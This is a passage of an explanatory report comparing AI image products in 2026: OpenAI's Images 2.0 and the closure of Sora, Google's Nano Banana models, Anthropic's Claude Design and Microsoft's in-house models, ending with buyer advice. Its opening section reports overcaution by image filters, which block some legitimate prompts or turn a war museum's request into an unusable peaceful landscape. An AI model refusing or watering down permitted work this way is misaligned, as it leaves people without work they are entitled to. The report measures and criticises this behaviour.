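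UltraText Bench provides the best available figure, reporting that the filters blocked about three in every 1,000 pictures. Most of those blocks came from a single comic prompt, so the risk of being blocked depends much more on the prompt than on luck. A crime novelist making a book cover could be blocked often, while a restaurant may never be.

Whether a prompt passes still depends partly on chance, because the model draws a new picture on each attempt and the last check judges that picture. In the OpenAI forum thread *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)* (2026), a user described a prompt that produced a picture the first time but nothing when they retried it with a different quality setting, though the thread doesn't establish that a filter was responsible.

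Some overcautious results are not refusals. If Thinking mode turns a legitimate request for a war museum's panel into a peaceful landscape, OpenAI's test would count the picture as safe, even though the museum can't use it.

OpenAI has been more open about another safety tool, a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. In November, it published a model card (OpenAI, 2026) with sections on the classifier's precision in real use, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called this a rare move in a field where platforms had relied on a handful of opaque classifiers. The card does not cover the filters around GPT Image 2, but similar information about those filters would answer many of the questions that the image system cards leave open.

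Until then, a buyer whose work comes close to breaking the content rules has to measure wrongful refusals directly. A medical publisher could collect 100 legitimate prompts for surgical drawings, wounds and anatomy, run each three times, and count both the refusals and the pictures too tame to use. Even if all 100 prompts work every time, up to about 3% of such prompts could still fail. The publisher should also include a few ordinary prompts, because if those fail too, the cause may be an outage or a software bug rather than the content policy.

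## Comparing OpenAI's offer with those of Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

A buyer in April 2026 could get finished pictures from OpenAI or Google, or editable designs from Anthropic. Microsoft was selling OpenAI's model to its cloud customers and soon put its own model into Bing and PowerPoint. OpenAI had just announced that it would shut down its video generator, Sora, to save computing power, but it kept using computing power to generate images.

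### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, four weeks before it released Images 2.0. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website shut down on 26 April, and the API was scheduled to end on 24 September. People could therefore use both the Sora app and Images 2.0 for five days.

Sora began as a video model in early 2024. The Sora app followed in September 2025 and let people put themselves into short generated videos. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) recounts that OpenAI hoped to build a social network around it. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%.

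OpenAI explained the Sora shutdown by saying it had to make trade-offs on products that use a lot of compute, or processing power, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson said that "as we focus and compute demand grows," the Sora team would concentrate on simulating the physical world for robotics.

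In a podcast interview released on 2 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted the company's chips and staff for its next generation of models and the agents they would power. He summed up the decision with "It's always about compute", as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* reported. OpenAI had considered putting Sora into ChatGPT. Altman said this would have led to "decisions to win that we just didn't want to make", according to the podcast's press release, iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026).

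The best-known figure for Sora's losses, $1 million a day, is weaker evidence. Kotaku's *OpenAI's Video Plagiarism App Sora Was Reportedly Losing $1 Million A Day* quotes the Wall Street Journal, which got the figure from one unnamed person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* gives the same sum as Sora's cost, which would be higher than its loss if the app had any income. Both articles report that Sora peaked at about a million users and then lost half of them. If these figures are right, OpenAI was losing roughly $1 to $2 a day on each user, and winning back those who left would probably have raised its costs.

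Sora also caused legal trouble. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested, according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Closing Sora removed only part of that risk, because people can also make fake still images of public figures.

The closure ended OpenAI's deal with Disney, which had agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence would have extended to ChatGPT's image generator, as 9to5Google noted. No money had changed hands when the deal ended. Altman said the companies were still looking for a way to work together, but no Disney licence was in place for users when Images 2.0 came out.

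When OpenAI closed Sora and dropped video, TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reported that ChatGPT would keep its image generator. When Images 2.0 came out, an OpenAI representative said the aim was to make image generation "more usable for real work, not just visual experimentation", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0*.

Images 2.0 fits OpenAI's turn from entertainment to work, and Marketing Edge called it the "first public dividend" of that strategy. But the decision to close Sora is very unlikely to have produced the model. Anonymous versions were already on Arena in early April, so OpenAI had presumably done most of the development before it gave up Sora.

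### Google's two image models

Google launched Nano Banana 2, formally Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on 26 February 2026. Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, said it combined Nano Banana Pro's abilities with the speed of Flash, Google's line of faster models. It cost about half as much as Google's flagship image generator, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Fortin and Alessio (2026), in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, recommended it to developers who need large numbers of pictures.

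Nano Banana 2 became the default in the Gemini app, while Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers could still choose Nano Banana Pro, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Nano Banana 2 as Default AI Image Model*. The table shows the options as of late April.

| Product | What it makes | Who could use it | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Pictures | Everyone, with Thinking mode for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | Long, accurate text and sets of up to eight related pictures |
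| Nano Banana 2 | Pictures from 512 pixels to 4K | Users of the Gemini app, and developers | Speed, a low price and current information from the web |
| Nano Banana Pro | Pictures | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, and developers | Finer creative control, according to Google |
| Claude Design | Prototypes, slides and other designs | Claude Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers | Text and layouts that stay editable |

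Google's offer was better for people who wanted free images with current facts. Nano Banana 2 could use real-time information from the web, according to Thurrott's *Google Starts Rolling Out Nano Banana 2 Image Generation Model*, whereas OpenAI limited web search to Thinking mode.

Thurrott also wrote that Nano Banana 2 matched the quality and reasoning of Nano Banana Pro, but in the GenOlympiad results, Pro succeeded about twice as often on difficult tasks. For subscribers who want a picture that meets many exact conditions, Pro is therefore worth trying before the default.

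GPT Image 2 was slightly ahead of Nano Banana 2 for long texts in English and Chinese. Nano Banana 2 was the safer choice for Arabic, Korean or Bengali, because researchers had tested it in those languages but had apparently not tested GPT Image 2 in them.

### How Anthropic's designs differ from pictures

Anthropic launched Claude Design four days before Images 2.0, as a research preview for making "designs, prototypes, slides, one-pagers, and more" by chatting with its AI model Claude. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic called its most capable vision model. A vision model can take in pictures but can't necessarily generate them.

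Claude Design builds its results from code. According to Marketing Edge, it produces working web pages in HTML, exports PowerPoint and PDF files, and can pass a design to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* describes the designer giving Claude existing assets and getting back a prototype with screens that people can click through, which a flat picture can't offer.

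The difference matters most when something has to change. In a web page, the price on a museum poster might be stored like this:

```html
<p class="price">Adults £8</p>
```

If a browser draws the poster from a text file, someone can raise the price by changing the 8 to a 9. The rest of the file stays the same, and the browser draws the new digit in the same font. A picture from GPT Image 2 stores the price only as pixels, so the model has to redraw at least that part of the poster and may alter the line below.

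Code also helps with charts, because a program can calculate each bar:

bar height = chart height × value / largest value

When code draws a chart 400 pixels high, values of 42 and 21 give bars of exactly 400 and 200 pixels, and anyone can inspect the numbers in the code. The only way to check a generated picture of the chart is to measure the bars.

The content can still be wrong. If Claude writes £18 instead of £8, the browser will display £18. Long words can also run out of their boxes. Code is a poor way to make a realistic photograph of a fox, so that picture has to come from a camera or an image generator.

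The best available measurement of the code approach is of GPT-6 Astra, not Claude. In GenOlympiad, Astra beat every image generator but still failed about six tasks in ten, so a diagram made from code needs checking too.

People can change a result in Claude Design by chatting, commenting on a specific spot, editing the text directly or moving sliders for spacing and colour, according to Chatly's *Anthropic Launches Claude Design for Teams*. At launch, Claude Design was off for Enterprise customers until an administrator turned it on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Design turns chatbot conversations into prototypes*.

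The design tools Figma, Canva and Adobe Firefly announced integrations with OpenAI's gpt-image-2 on launch day, according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. A designer can then put editable text on top of a generated picture, but any lettering the model drew in the picture is still made of pixels.

### Microsoft's switch to its own model

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models but also competes with OpenAI in image generation. It made its own MAI-Image-2.5 the default in Bing Image Creator, which Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* now describes as "100% in-house by default". PowerPoint uses the same model to turn one picture into another, and Microsoft says this reduced its GPU costs there by up to 84% compared with GPT Image 2.

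If a batch of these edits cost $100 in GPU time with GPT Image 2, it would cost at least $16 with Microsoft's model. Microsoft gives only the maximum saving, for one feature of one program, and doesn't state the average saving or the quality settings. The saving is a believable reason for Microsoft to switch, since even a much smaller one would add up across PowerPoint's users, but it doesn't show that the pictures are equally good.

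Developers do not automatically get the saving either. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* lists output from the model at $47 per million tokens, compared with $30 for GPT Image 2. Input costs the same for both, so a picture from MAI-Image-2.5 is cheaper only if it uses less than about 64% as many output tokens (30 / 47) as one from GPT Image 2. A developer can check this by making the same ten pictures with each model and comparing the bills.

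People who make pictures in PowerPoint don't have to think about tokens, but the model that generates the pictures can change. A company that approved PowerPoint's image feature when it used OpenAI's model may therefore want to repeat its checks on faces, logos and text.

### The choice in December 2026

OpenAI's 2.6 models can produce SVG files, which brings the company a little closer to Claude Design because designers can recolour or move individual shapes. Before relying on this output for a poster, a designer should check that the words are still text, because software can also save letters as outlines, which can't be retyped.

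Microsoft's newer model, MAI-Image-2.7, was level with GPT Image 2 on Arena in November. No Google model ranked above it, so Google was no longer OpenAI's closest rival at making pictures people like. Google may still be the better choice for difficult pictures, because Nano Banana Pro leads in GenOlympiad.

Nano Banana 2 is now nine months old and Claude Design nearly eight. Anthropic has released newer models than Opus 4.7, including Claude Fable 5, and Claude Design may well run on one of them. Before paying, buyers should check the current model, plan and export formats on Google's and Anthropic's sites, especially for Claude Design, which started as a research preview.

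### What OpenAI gains from images

ChatGPT and Gemini both grew after releasing popular image models in 2025, which suggests that an image generator can bring people to a chatbot. Other improvements and advertising may also have contributed, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the image models.

Journalists expected OpenAI to try for the same effect again. *OpenAI Beefs Up ChatGPT’s Image Generation Model* argued that a new image model can revive interest, particularly if people start altering pictures of themselves as a joke. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users in February, by OpenAI's count, and *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop ‘Renaissance’* suggested that Images 2.0 could help it reach a billion. That is a plausible guess about OpenAI's motives, but the interest may not last, as half of Sora's users left within months.

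There is better evidence that OpenAI wanted workplace customers. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told employees in March that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards productive uses and pausing all "side quests", according to a CNBC report cited in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The "real work" statement about Images 2.0 followed a month later. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) noted that businesses had held back from earlier image generators because of their flaws. More accurate text and layouts were an obvious way to win them over. OpenAI's published weekly totals count images, not paying companies, so they can't show whether the plan worked.

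Computing cost is a good explanation for the end of Sora but not for the launch of Images 2.0. At OpenAI's list price for a low-quality square picture, the 3 billion images a week that it reported in September would sell for about $2.6 million a day. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but even half that amount would exceed Sora's reported daily loss. Images may therefore not be cheap for OpenAI in total, but far more people use them than the 500,000 or so who used Sora, and some of those people pay through subscriptions or the API.

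The idea that OpenAI closed Sora to prepare for a share offering comes mostly from commentators. According to TheWrap, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI might consider going public as early as the last quarter of 2026. Axios interpreted the closure as a way to cut costs and legal exposure before an offering, and NBC News also noted the timing. In its statement on Sora, OpenAI talked about focus and computing power instead.

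Investors would like lower costs, more users and more business customers, so this theory is hard to test because almost any sensible decision by OpenAI in 2026 would fit it. It may be true, but the reasons OpenAI gave publicly already explain why the company would drop a shrinking video app and keep a popular image generator.

### What a teacher, a shop and a design team should choose

**A teacher** wants a diagram of the water cycle, with arrows labelled evaporation, condensation, precipitation and runoff. The cheapest good method is to generate only the scenery for free in ChatGPT or Gemini, and add the arrows and labels in slide software. The KnowVis tests suggest that image generators are better at drawing a cloud and a mountain than at connecting them correctly, and students would learn something false from a single reversed arrow. The teacher can also remove some of the labels and reuse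 the picture as a quiz next year.

If the drawing itself has to be exact, as with an electrical circuit or a graph, it is better to have a language model write it as code. The teacher should still trace every wire or check every point. Buying a Claude subscription for one diagram is unnecessary, because ordinary chatbots can write drawing code too.

Suppose a shop needs 1,000 realistic photographs of its products in attractive rooms and will rarely edit them. An image generator suits it better than Claude Design. Flare 2.6 is a sensible first choice because OpenAI is about to shut down gpt-image-2, and its models have become better since gpt-image-2 at preserving the subject of a reference photo. Nano Banana 2 and Microsoft's latest model are worth testing alongside it.

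Showing the product correctly matters much more than price when choosing a supplier, because one at half the price of GPT Image 2 would save the shop only about $27 on all 1,000 pictures at medium quality. Neurohive warned that GPT Image 2 was unreliable for logos with an exact shape and that its style drifted between sessions. The shop can avoid the logo problem by generating an empty room and pasting in a photograph of the real product. To keep the style more consistent, it can upload the same reference picture of a room with every request.

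**A design team** that updates the prices in a 12-slide sales presentation every month should start with Claude Design, because the team needs to change words without disturbing anything else. If the slides were generated images, every update would mean redrawing all 12. If each image had a 95% chance of coming back without an unwanted change, all 12 would be fine only about 54% of the time (0.95¹²), so somebody would have to proofread the whole presentation every month.

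The team can still use Images 2.6 for photographs and illustrations, as long as they contain no text. Before committing, it should export a real presentation to PowerPoint, open it on a colleague's computer, and try changing a price, a font and the colour of a chart. If the text is part of a picture or the layout falls apart, the team may be better off building the slides in its usual software and using AI only for the images.
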